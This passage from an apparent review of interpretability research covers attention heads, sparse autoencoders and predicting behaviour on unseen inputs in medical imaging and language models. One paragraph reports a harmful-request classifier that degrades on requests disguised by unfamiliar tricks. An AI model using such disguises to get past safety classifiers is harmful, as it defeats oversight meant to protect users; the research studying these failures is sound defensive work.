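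Later reader experiments had similar results. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation. About half trusted the incorrect ones, and saliency maps led to the most false diagnoses. With the best format, a box around the suspicious area plus a written report, 32% of the diagnoses were still false and another 20% were partly false. Each format was tested with only one incorrect case, so an unusually difficult X-ray could have made a format look worse than it is.

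*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% after seeing an AI prediction, and 88.5% after also seeing a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and part of it may have come from seeing the scans again, because the map came last. In another, 118 people who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of saliency map and said they found the counterfactuals easier to understand. However, liking an explanation is a poor predictor of whether it helps people catch mistakes.

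Explanations can improve accuracy when the network is mostly right. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises an experiment by Prinster and colleagues that compared two kinds of explanation. Radiologists were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's advice, when the explanations pointed to features in the image than when they relied on typical examples. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations, and experts did not gain significantly. If explanations make doctors more receptive to advice, they could also make inexperienced doctors easier to mislead when the advice is wrong. Other research summarised in the 2025 paper found that people often accepted wrong AI suggestions unless the software made them stop and review the case deliberately.

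## Studies of the inner workings of medical image networks

A saliency map shows where in an image a network may be responding, but not which parts of the network respond or how the rest of the network uses their output. Researchers have started to look for these parts in medical networks, mostly by studying attention heads, which carry information from one part of an image to another, and features that a second network extracts from a layer's activations. Finding a part that responds to chest drains doesn't prove that the network's diagnosis relies on the drains, and some research teams didn't test whether it does.

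### How an attention head works

Attention heads are components of transformers, the design behind most language models and many recent image networks. ViT-Base/16, a widely used vision transformer, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 square patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds one extra list, the summary, from which it will produce its final answer. Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads, and each head copies some information from the patches into the summary. (Heads also move information between patches.)

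To do this, a head computes a score *s*ᵢ for each patch and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*a*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + …)

It then adds *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … to the summary, where *a*ᵢ is the head's attention to patch *i* and *v*ᵢ is the information the head extracts from that patch.

Suppose an X-ray has only three patches, a corner with an attention score of 3 and two lungs with scores of 1 each. The corner gets 79% of the attention and each lung gets about 11%. If the head extracts a value of 0.1 from the corner and 2 from each lung, the corner contributes 0.08 to the summary and the two lungs together contribute 0.43. Most of the information therefore comes from the lungs, even though the corner gets most of the attention. Later layers may also not use what the head adds.

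Attention weights are weak evidence of what a model relies on. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review mainly of language models, early researchers assumed the weights were a reliable guide, but experiments from 2019 onwards proved they were not. Researchers then turned to ablation, which means disabling a component to see what changes. They found that some attention heads have specialised jobs, but that they could remove most heads without a catastrophic loss of performance.

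### A head that attends to stamped text

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for an attention head that might let a network use the text hospitals stamp in the corner of an X-ray as a shortcut. They ran a ViT-Base/16 trained only on everyday photographs on 200 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection. On the first X-ray, head 10 of layer 8 put 34.6% of its attention on one patch of text in the top left corner, about 68 times what the patch would get if attention were spread evenly. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4%.

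They then compared the head's average attention to the nine patches in that corner with its average attention to 36 patches in the centre. They counted an X-ray as affected if the corner average was more than twice the centre average, which was true of 123 of the 200 (62%). The ratio averaged 57.5 in these X-rays, but it becomes very large when the centre gets almost no attention. In a typical affected X-ray, the nine corner patches together got about 15% of the head's attention, much less than in the first example. The same head behaved this way on 79% of 200 NIH X-rays, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi found similar heads in two related networks.

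To find out what attracted the head, they edited the corner. When they covered it with plain grey, the head attended to the grey square even more. They then used inpainting, which fills an area with texture that matches its surroundings. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 X-rays. Attention to the centre rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the affected X-rays and hardly changed in the others (0.99). Something in the corner clearly attracts this head, but it may not be the text itself. Inpainting removes all sharp contrast along with the letters, and the head's response to a blank square suggests that contrast alone is enough to attract it.

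Muhumuza and Kalenzi also report that the behaviour survives fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task. In one experiment they retrained only the last two of the twelve layers. The head is in layer 8, so neither its weights nor its inputs could change, and the experiment could not test whether it survives fine-tuning. In the other they retrained every layer, and 121 of the 123 affected X-rays stayed affected. This is a fairer test, but they used only 200 images and made smaller changes to the earlier layers, so the head had little opportunity to change. The total number of affected X-rays rose from 123 to 125, and they suggest that fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour, but an increase of two is far too small to support that.

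### Hidden by redundancy, or not used

None of this shows that the head affects a diagnosis. To test that, Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head in a public classifier of the same design, already fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays. They then disabled two more heads along with it.

| Heads disabled | Diagnoses changed, affected X-rays | Diagnoses changed, other X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Head 10 of layer 8 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
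| All three | 9.8% | 11.7% |

Disabling these heads changed slightly fewer diagnoses among the affected X-rays than among the others, whereas it should have changed more if the classifier relied on the stamped text through these heads. In a second classifier, disabling the first head changed one of 200 diagnoses.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network compensates for the loss of three components because many others carry the same information about the text. If they are right, the classifier has a dangerous fault that ordinary testing misses. They write that "mechanistic auditing finds what behavioural testing cannot". A simpler reading is that the diagnosis depends very little, or not at all, on the text. The two readings lead to different expectations.

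| Intervention | If many components carry the text signal and the diagnosis relies on it | If the diagnosis does not rely on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one head | Little or no specific effect | No specific effect |
| Disable every component that carries the signal | Diagnoses change, mostly in affected X-rays | No specific effect |
| Erase or replace the text in the X-ray | Diagnoses change, mostly in affected X-rays | No specific effect |

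Disabling one attention head can't distinguish between the two interpretations. Disabling three might have, but Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose the second and third heads because those heads concentrated their attention on few patches, and did not show that either head attends to text. Their measurements suggest that neither does, since both heads attend over much shorter distances than the first.

Erasing the text would show whether it affects the diagnoses, because erasure removes the signal from every component at once. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had the inpainted X-rays and the classifiers, but they report only how inpainting changed attention. They argue that the signal is too strong to be unimportant based on those attention measurements, which describe the head rather than the output.

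The simpler reading fits the evidence better, though it isn't proven. So few diagnoses changed that the three-head comparison has a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points, so a modest effect is still possible. But the stronger claim, that behavioural testing cannot find such a fault, is wrong on either reading, because changing the text changes any diagnosis that relies on it, as swapping the side markers did for the COVID-19 networks. The head does suggest which part of the image to edit.

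Disabling heads can have a clear effect when a network relies on text. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a family of networks that learn to match pictures with captions and can easily be fooled by misleading words in a picture. They disabled heads starting with those that attended most to text, skipping any whose removal didn't help on pictures with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. Disabling at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on everyday photographs stamped with misleading words by up to 22 points. In a version of CLIP for skin lesions, misleading words cut accuracy by up to 22%, and disabling heads recovered most of the loss.

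Several heads carried the text signal in these networks too, and disabling them together still had a large and specific effect. The comparison isn't perfect, because the words named a wrong answer and CLIP learns from captions, so it is more likely to respond to words than an X-ray classifier is to respond to a hospital code. Hufe and colleagues also knew about the failure before they looked for the heads.

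### Sparse autoencoders

Designers build attention heads into a network, but the features the network learns are harder to find because they rarely match single units. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many units.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It takes the activations *h* of one layer, rewrites them as a much longer list *f* in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list. In the standard form, which Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, applied to chest X-rays, the two steps are

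*f* = max(0, *E*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

*ĥ* = *Df* + *b*

where *E* and *D* are tables of adjustable weights and *b* and *c* are lists of adjustable constants. Each entry of *f* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *D* is its direction, the pattern it adds to the activations. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them. The weight *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

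Suppose a layer has two units but represents three things:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Chest drain | (1, 0) |
| Text marker | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Collapsed lung | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Let *E* contain the same three directions, and let *b* and *c* be zero. An X-ray with a drain produces the activations (2, 0). Multiplying by *E* gives 2, −1 and −1, and the negative values become zero, so *f* is (2, 0, 0). The only nonzero entry is the one for the drain, and the autoencoder reconstructs (2, 0) exactly.

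An X-ray with both a drain and a collapsed lung produces the sum of their patterns, (1, −1.73). For this X-ray, *f* is (1, 0, 1), which identifies the right two features but at half their true strength, and the reconstruction error is 1. Autoencoders depend on few features being active at once, and this one underestimates both features when they occur together, as drains and collapsed lungs often do.

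The example also shows that a network can represent a feature without relying on it. Suppose the network computes its final total, *w* · *h*, by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the results. If *w* is (0, −1), a drain contributes nothing to the total and a collapsed lung contributes 0.87 per unit of strength. If *w* is (1, −1), a drain contributes 1 and a collapsed lung only 0.37. The autoencoder finds the same features in both networks, but only the second relies on drains. To measure reliance, researchers have to remove a feature's contribution from the activations, or add more of it, and record how the output changes.

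### Features in medical foundation models

Renzulli and colleagues trained their autoencoder on MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for chest X-rays, and turned its 512 activations into 8,192 features. They gave MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text, the X-rays that activated each feature most, and it generated a description of the feature. To test each description, they had MedGemma use it to pick out which of a new set of X-rays activated the feature, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Twenty-one different descriptions scored above 70%, compared with two for MedCLIP's original activations. The best scored 82%.

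Most of these features correspond to familiar findings, such as fluid around the right lung. One feature's description combines a collapsed right lung with tubes and lines, which could reflect the chest-drain problem. Renzulli and colleagues didn't test whether any of MedCLIP's outputs rely on that feature, so the study describes what MedCLIP represents but doesn't predict any failures.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, studied two foundation models on a larger scale, using 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. For one of the models, BiomedParse, ten features recovered 87.8% of the full model's AUC for recognising anatomy. This percentage overstates their performance because an AUC of 0.5 is chance. The full model scored 0.907 and the ten features about 0.80, which is roughly 73% of the full model's advantage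 over chance.

Their most useful result is that accurate reconstruction is not evidence that an autoencoder's features are meaningful. They also trained autoencoders on an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. The best of these reconstructed the activations almost as well as the autoencoders for the trained model did (0.915 against 0.941 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the features were of little use for recognising anatomy, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.65. The scans contained only normal anatomy, so this study could not have predicted a diagnostic failure either.

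In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) tested whether descriptions of features predict behaviour in MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. A language model wrote descriptions for nearly all of the 16,384 features, working from text alone because the researchers did not trust it to read X-rays. Only 288 features (1.8%) had descriptions that reliably predicted when the feature would be active, and 46% had descriptions that scored no better than chance.

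The team then took some of the clearest features and added extra amounts of each to the model's activations while it generated reports. If a feature's description is right, strengthening the feature should change only the part of the report it describes. Even for the best feature, this happened in only 11.3% of reports. About 35% of reports didn't change at all, and for several features more than half changed only in unintended ways. In one case the team strengthened a feature described as notifying a doctor by telephone, and the new report mentioned a collapsed lung that the original had ruled out.

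The test itself partly explains this poor result. Adding more "fluid around the lungs" to a report that already mentions fluid should change nothing, and the researchers used the crude method of adding the same amount at every word. Still, someone who predicted the effects from the descriptions would mostly have been wrong. Even a feature that is a good indicator of what is in the model's input can be a poor predictor of what the model will write.

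### Answers that change with the wording

Medical models that answer typed questions about an X-ray may change their answer when a doctor rewords the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, measured this with 26,850 questions and 92,856 rewordings that another language model judged equivalent. From 3% to 37% of rewordings flipped the answer between yes and no, depending on the model and the X-ray collection.

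A low flip rate isn't necessarily a good sign. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the largest version of MedGemma gave the same answer as before to 85% of questions, while a smaller version did so for 66%. The largest version also had the lower flip rate, and it may be more consistent partly because it relies less on the X-ray.

Sadanandan and Behzadan then looked for a cause inside the smaller model. They collected 158 clear cases where rewording a question flipped the answer, and compared the autoencoder features for the two wordings. Feature 3818, which responds to formal language, often changed a great deal. Its strength was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" When it is active, the model tends to report findings less often.

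The researchers tested this by intervention. Removing the change in this one feature undid 45% of the shift between yes and no on average, and completely reversed 23 of the 158 flips. Setting the feature to zero for every question cut the share of questions with a flip from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Doing the same to another feature of similar strength left the share of flips almost unchanged, at 15.4%. The intervention also helped on Spanish X-rays, where flips fell from 42.4% to 33.8%, although the researchers had found the feature using X-rays from Boston.

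This is much better evidence than a description alone, and a doctor could use it to predict that a casual question is more likely to get a yes. The prediction is loose, though. In one of the paper's five printed examples, the casual question got a no and the formal one a yes. The feature distinguished flips from non-flips with an AUC of 0.76, but it has no practical value for forecasting a particular pair of questions, because running the model on both is just as easy.

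Ordinary testing revealed the flips, and reducing them doesn't require knowledge of the model's internals. Automatically rewriting each question into a standard form reduced flips to 12.4%. A hospital could instead offer doctors a fixed menu of questions. A model set to give its most likely answer will answer the same question about the same X-ray the same way every time, although that answer could still be wrong.

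### Chest drains without drain labels

The experiment most relevant to a hospital or regulator addresses the familiar fault in which a network detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines whether a language model can identify the misleading features inside a network and whether training can then stop the network from relying on them.

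To make the fault as severe as possible, the researchers used 1,152 training X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. Either cue therefore predicted the label equally well. They ran the X-rays through RAD-DINO, a radiology foundation model, with its weights fixed, and trained only a final layer that turned its 768 activations into a diagnosis.

A sparse autoencoder extracted 12,288 features from RAD-DINO, and the team kept the 120 that best separated the two halves of the training set. For each feature, the team gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 five X-rays that highlighted the areas the feature responded to, and the model scored from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a misleading cue. One version of the instructions explained the problem with drains, while the other did not mention drains but listed medical devices, image borders and printed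 text as examples of misleading cues. With the second version, the model flagged 38 features, including ones for drains, heart monitor leads and image edges.

The team used the flagged features to sort a separate pool of 600 X-rays into those with strong and weak signs of a misleading cue. The average difference in activations between the two groups gave a direction *v*, and further directions captured variations in the cue. Training then added a penalty for relying on them. In its simplest form, for a final layer with weights *w*, the new quantity to minimise is

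ordinary penalty + *λ*(*w* · *v*)²

The two-weight pneumonia network from earlier shows why this can work. Its training data fixed only the sum of the lung weight *a* and the marker weight *b*, at about 6.8. Adding *λb*² to the penalty favors values of *b* closer to 0, so training ends with *b* at 0 and *a* at 6.8. The network could still represent the marker, but its output would no longer depend on it.

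Fel and colleagues tested the trained models on four groups of patients, one for each combination of having or not having a collapsed lung and a drain. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on data in which drains and collapsed lungs were unrelated. Several versions of the new penalty, using only the features the language model had flagged, matched or exceeded 56.0%.

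These figures are very uncertain, because each test group had only 25 patients. For an accuracy of 56.0% on 25 patients, the usual formula gives a range of about 37% to 73% for the true value, and for 33.3% it gives 18% to 53%. The figures are averages over three random seeds, but repeating the training doesn't add patients. If the two networks had been tested on different people, the gap of 23 points would have a margin of error of 27 points. Using the same patients for both probably makes the comparison more precise than that, so the improvement over ordinary training may well be real. The claim to have exceeded balanced training is much weaker, since a single patient accounts for 4 points of accuracy.

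Taking the worst of four small groups also lowers the score. A network that was truly 60% accurate in every group would typically score about 50% in its worst one. Even allowing for this, none of these networks would be fit for a clinic, because tossing a coin would be 50% accurate in every group. The penalty seems to have turned a network that was systematically misled by drains into one that does little better than chance on its hardest group.

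The method also relied on drain labels. The team gave the language model none, but used them to balance the pool of 600 X-rays, so that it contained equal numbers of all four kinds of patient. They also used a validation set with drain labels to choose the strength of the penalty and the number of directions. A developer whose data had the original fault would lack both the balanced pool and the labelled validation set. If they did have 600 balanced X-rays, they could train on those instead.

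The method identified the cue well. The directions built from the 38 flagged features captured 98% of the length of the direction that the team calculated from real drain labels. So the language model's list contained the cause of the failure, and someone who read it could have predicted errors on patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. But researchers had known about this failure since 2020, and Fel and colleagues built the training set to produce it. The list also contained many other possible causes, and the team reports only the effect of penalising them together, so it is unclear whether anyone could have told from the list alone that drains would cause the failure and image borders would not.

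## Experiments that forecast behaviour on unseen inputs from a network's internals

The most direct way to test whether people understand a network is to let them inspect it on familiar inputs and then have them predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. Fel and colleagues could not take this test with chest drains because they already knew which patients the network would fail on. A few other teams have run it, but with text and strings of brackets instead of medical images, so their results apply only by analogy to networks that read scans.

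Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that every claim about a network's internals should lead to predictions that could turn out wrong. Familiar data can fit several such claims, just as it can fit several networks. They imagine a translation program trained on text in which every doctor is male and every male character is a doctor. A unit that responds to doctors and a unit that responds to men would behave identically on this text, so only new text could reveal which unit the program has. Using their own judgement, they rate four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and attention, and conclude that none yet gives claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The results of the experiments below partly conflict with these ratings.

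### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the brackets pair up properly, which means that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when reading from the left. If *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* of *n* brackets, the rules are

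counting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

nesting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*

| String | Opening | Closing | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | 3 | 3 | Accept | Accept |
| `())(((` | 4 | 2 | Reject | Reject |
| `())(()` | 3 | 3 | Accept | Reject |

The training data contained only strings like the first two, on which the rules agree. Every network learned to label such strings with at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like the third, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an improper order. They treated rejection as correct, so a network that only counts brackets would score 0% and one that checks nesting would score 100%.

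Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. With everything else the same, changing the random starting weights or the order of the training data could change the score by more than 90 points. Testing on familiar strings did not reveal these differences, just as testing on scans from the training hospital could not distinguish the lung rule from the marker rule.

Eighteen networks instead accepted an unfamiliar string if its first bracket was an opening one. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the improper ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. If so, forecasting takes more than finding out which rule a network follows on familiar data, because the network may follow a different rule on other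 data.

### Attention as a clue to the rule

The networks had one to three layers, each with two or four attention heads. They gave their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers measured how much attention each head gave to each bracket from that marker. They called a bracket a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to and including it (*o*(*j*) < *c*(*j*)). In `())(((`, only the third bracket is a violation.

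A head tracks violations in a string if a single attention threshold separates them from all the other brackets. For example, a head that gives 40% of its attention to the third bracket of `())(((` and 12% to each of the other five tracks the violation. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this for at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. The counting rule does not depend on the position of violations, so a head that tracks them on familiar strings suggests that the network checks nesting.

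This guess was mostly right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head later rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. Of the networks that rejected most of these strings, 68% had such a head, so the absence of one was weaker evidence. The 96% figure overstates how useful the heads were for prediction, because most two-layer networks favoured nesting anyway.

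A harder test compares the heads with other sources of information. The table gives the AUC for picking out the networks that checked nesting, with 0.5 being chance. The training settings are the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay, which pushes weights to stay small during training. In the last column, the predictor was tested on networks with combinations of layer number and weight decay that it had not been fitted to.

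| Information used | Random selection of networks | Unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had seen other networks trained the same way could therefore forecast a network's rule better from its training settings than from its internals. The internals were a moderately good guide when the settings were new.

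The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 is probably weak evidence about the effect of new settings, because the definition of a hierarchical head stayed the same. The random selection, unlike the other test, included single-layer networks, which were easy to classify because they never had these heads and never learned nesting.

### Heads that oppose the rule they predict

Li and colleagues found two kinds of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always give more attention to violations than to other brackets. Sign-matching heads do so only if the whole string has more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise do the reverse. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching kind.

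To see what the heads contribute, the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, which erases any pattern. Networks with violation-detecting heads then did worse on the unfamiliar strings, as expected if those heads help check nesting, but networks with sign-matching heads did better. A sign-matching head is therefore evidence that a network will check nesting, even though the head makes that checking less reliable. Altering one head at a time gave the same result, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

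This result holds when the researchers classify heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings. But when they used only familiar strings, which are all an inspector would have before deployment, ablation tended to lower accuracy on unfamiliar strings in networks with either kind of head. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on unfamiliar ones.

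Flattening the attention in the ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed accuracy on unfamiliar strings a great deal. The two effects had a correlation of just 0.24 across the networks, partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly moved and so left little variation to correlate. Even so, an ablation that changes nothing on scans from the training hospital is poor evidence that the component will not matter elsewhere. Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head that attends to stamped text with almost no effect on 200 X-rays, but that head could still matter on other scans.

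### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" should become "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network could do this by moving either the first helping verb or the main clause's helping verb to the front. These were the same word in every training sentence. They differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", which becomes "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" under the first rule and "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" under the second.

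This time the researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that gave more than 20% of its attention to the main clause's helping verb in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head. The rates they report imply that 45 of these 59 mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 networks without one. Predicting the rule only for networks with such a head would therefore have been right for 57 of the 79, compared with 53 if it were predicted for every network.

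The head was therefore only a weak predictor of a network's behaviour, and its definition may explain why. In familiar sentences the main clause's helping verb is also the first helping verb, so a head that attends to the first one also meets the definition. Removing the heads' attention patterns changed performance on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The heads were a sign of the rule in some networks, but there is no evidence that any network needed them to apply it.

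### Predicting individual mistakes

A hospital would also like to know which individual answers are wrong. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this for one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks.

In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "Then, Anna and Tom were working at the school. Tom decided to give a book to" and has to supply the name that appears only once, Anna. Earlier research had suggested that language models do this by working out whether that name came first or second, then giving the name in that position. To find the part of the model's activations that carries the position, the researchers looked for a part that, when copied from one sentence into another, makes the model give the name in the copied position.

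Their first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model used this mechanism for a new sentence. Suppose the new sentence has unusual names and the model answers with the first one. The researchers copy the position part of its activations into *k* familiar sentences that the model had answered correctly. If that part really carries the value "first", the model should now give the first name in each of them. The score is

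(number of familiar sentences in which the model gives the expected name) / *k*

If nine out of ten copies work, the original answer is probably right. If only four work, the model probably reached its answer some other way, and the answer is suspect.

The second method, value probing, takes less computation because it needs no copying. The researchers train a simple linear classifier on familiar sentences to predict the position from the same activations. The score is the probability of the classifier's top prediction. If the classifier predicts "first" with a probability of 97%, the mechanism seems to be working, whereas 55% suggests that the model has not clearly computed the position.

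Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with an ordinary probe, a classifier trained to spot wrong answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives each method's AUC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones after various changes to the prompts. For confidence, each row shows the best of several scores.

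| Change to the task | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names in the task above | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| New currency sign in a question about prices | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Misleading extra option in exam questions | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Longer passages in a test of feigned ignorance of Harry Potter | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

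Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings, with an average AUC 13.84% higher than earlier methods. On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe often did as well or better. For the question about prices, the probe's AUC was 0.96 with the usual currency sign but 0.63 with a new one. Many features correlate with mistakes on familiar data, but most stop doing so when the data changes.

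The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence grew with the size of the change. In a task about which country a city is in, the researchers put examples from a single country in the prompt. Vietnamese examples barely affected the model's accuracy, and both methods had an AUC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The AUC fell to 0.74 for confidence but stayed at 0.93 for counterfactual simulation.

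These are the best results so far for predicting mistakes from internals, but the method detects only mechanisms that have broken down, not those that work perfectly on the wrong cue. For example, a portable machine's marker really does cause the pneumonia network to flag an X-ray, so copying the "marker" part of its activations into its activations for other X-rays would always have the expected effect. The network would therefore get a high score at the second hospital while missing most of the pneumonia there. Huang and colleagues did not test this kind of failure, because the changes they chose left the correct way of solving each task the same.

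Both methods also have to run the model on the new input. A hospital could use them before deployment to list doubtful cases among its own unlabelled scans, but not to forecast failures on scans it does not yet have.

### Whether a useful clue has to be a cause

The two papers seem to disagree. Huang and colleagues conclude that features that cause the output predict mistakes most reliably, while Li and colleagues predict behaviour from heads that do not cause it and sometimes counteract it.

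Most of the disagreement arises because the two teams predicted different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks with similar training. A head can be a by-product of learning to check nesting and still show that a network has learned it. They measured the heads only on familiar strings, so a change in the data could not affect the measurement. Huang and colleagues studied one model and measured its activations on each new input. There is no reason to expect a feature that merely accompanies mistakes on familiar inputs to keep doing so when the inputs change, but the model can hardly produce a right answer by its usual mechanism if that mechanism has failed.

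Huang and colleagues also found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted mistakes poorly. This is probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

Huang and colleagues found causal features by experimenting on familiar data, and those features stayed useful elsewhere, but Li and colleagues found that ablating a component on familiar data is a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. The type of experiment may explain the difference. Flattening all the attention in a network tests only whether performance drops, so it misses the damage when the network has other ways of solving the task. Copying a value from one input to another tests whether the network produces a specific new answer, which is much less likely to happen by accident. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has run both experiments on the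 same networks.

### Features that change their meaning

A forecast that relies on a feature's description will fail if the description is true only of familiar data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a clear case in the language model Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few active features, had produced a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". In English, this feature alone could distinguish sentences containing the phrase "living room" from others with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

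They tested such features more widely by building classifiers from them for 113 tasks. For eight of these tasks, they also tested the classifiers on altered data, with changes such as another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The classifiers often did worse on the altered data than ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations. Discarding features that looked irrelevant helped only a little, when it helped at all. Most of the loss seems to have come from features that were relevant only on text like the training data.

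Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had similar results in 2025 on a task closer to AI safety, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Some of the requests were disguised by tricks absent from the training data. A classifier using about 20 sparse features worked on familiar requests but was distinctly worse on those with new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to an ordinary linear classifier. The team has since made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still uses them to look for misleading cues in datasets.

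Smith and colleagues report that the ordinary linear classifier, which also used the model's activations, was nearly perfect even on the new tricks. The activations therefore contained information that carried over to new data, and the autoencoder lost some of it. But such a classifier is of limited use for forecasting because it outputs only a label. The sparse features were supposed to come with descriptions that people could reason from, but these features failed to transfer.

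These experiments also test whether features can classify inputs, not whether they predict what the model will do. They still bear indirectly on forecasting. Someone who used that feature to predict how a model would treat French text about living rooms would have started from a mistaken belief about the feature, whatever the model's output.

### A failure predicted from attention heads

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give an example of a forecast that worked. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In their main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. It assigned a probability of 79% to a line break.

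To predict a line break, the model has to count characters, and some of its attention heads find the start of the line by attending to the previous line break. The researchers found that, in records of changes to computer code, these heads also attended to the symbol "@@", which marks the start of a changed passage. This suggested that putting "@@" into ordinary prose might upset the count. When they inserted it into the passage about aluminium without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as expected, and the model's prediction of a line break was disrupted.

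To test whether any odd symbol would have the same effect, the team tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely continuation. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mainly symbols from computer code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. This pattern is better evidence for the explanation than the single success with "@@".

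Anyone could have found the same failure from outside by trying the 180 pairs, but they would have needed a reason to insert pairs of characters into prose, which here came from studying the internals. Sparse features also worked better here than in the classification experiments. Gurnee and colleagues report that they made little progress on the counting mechanism until they had a dictionary of 10 million such features to show them what to look for.

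### Obstacles in a single large medical model

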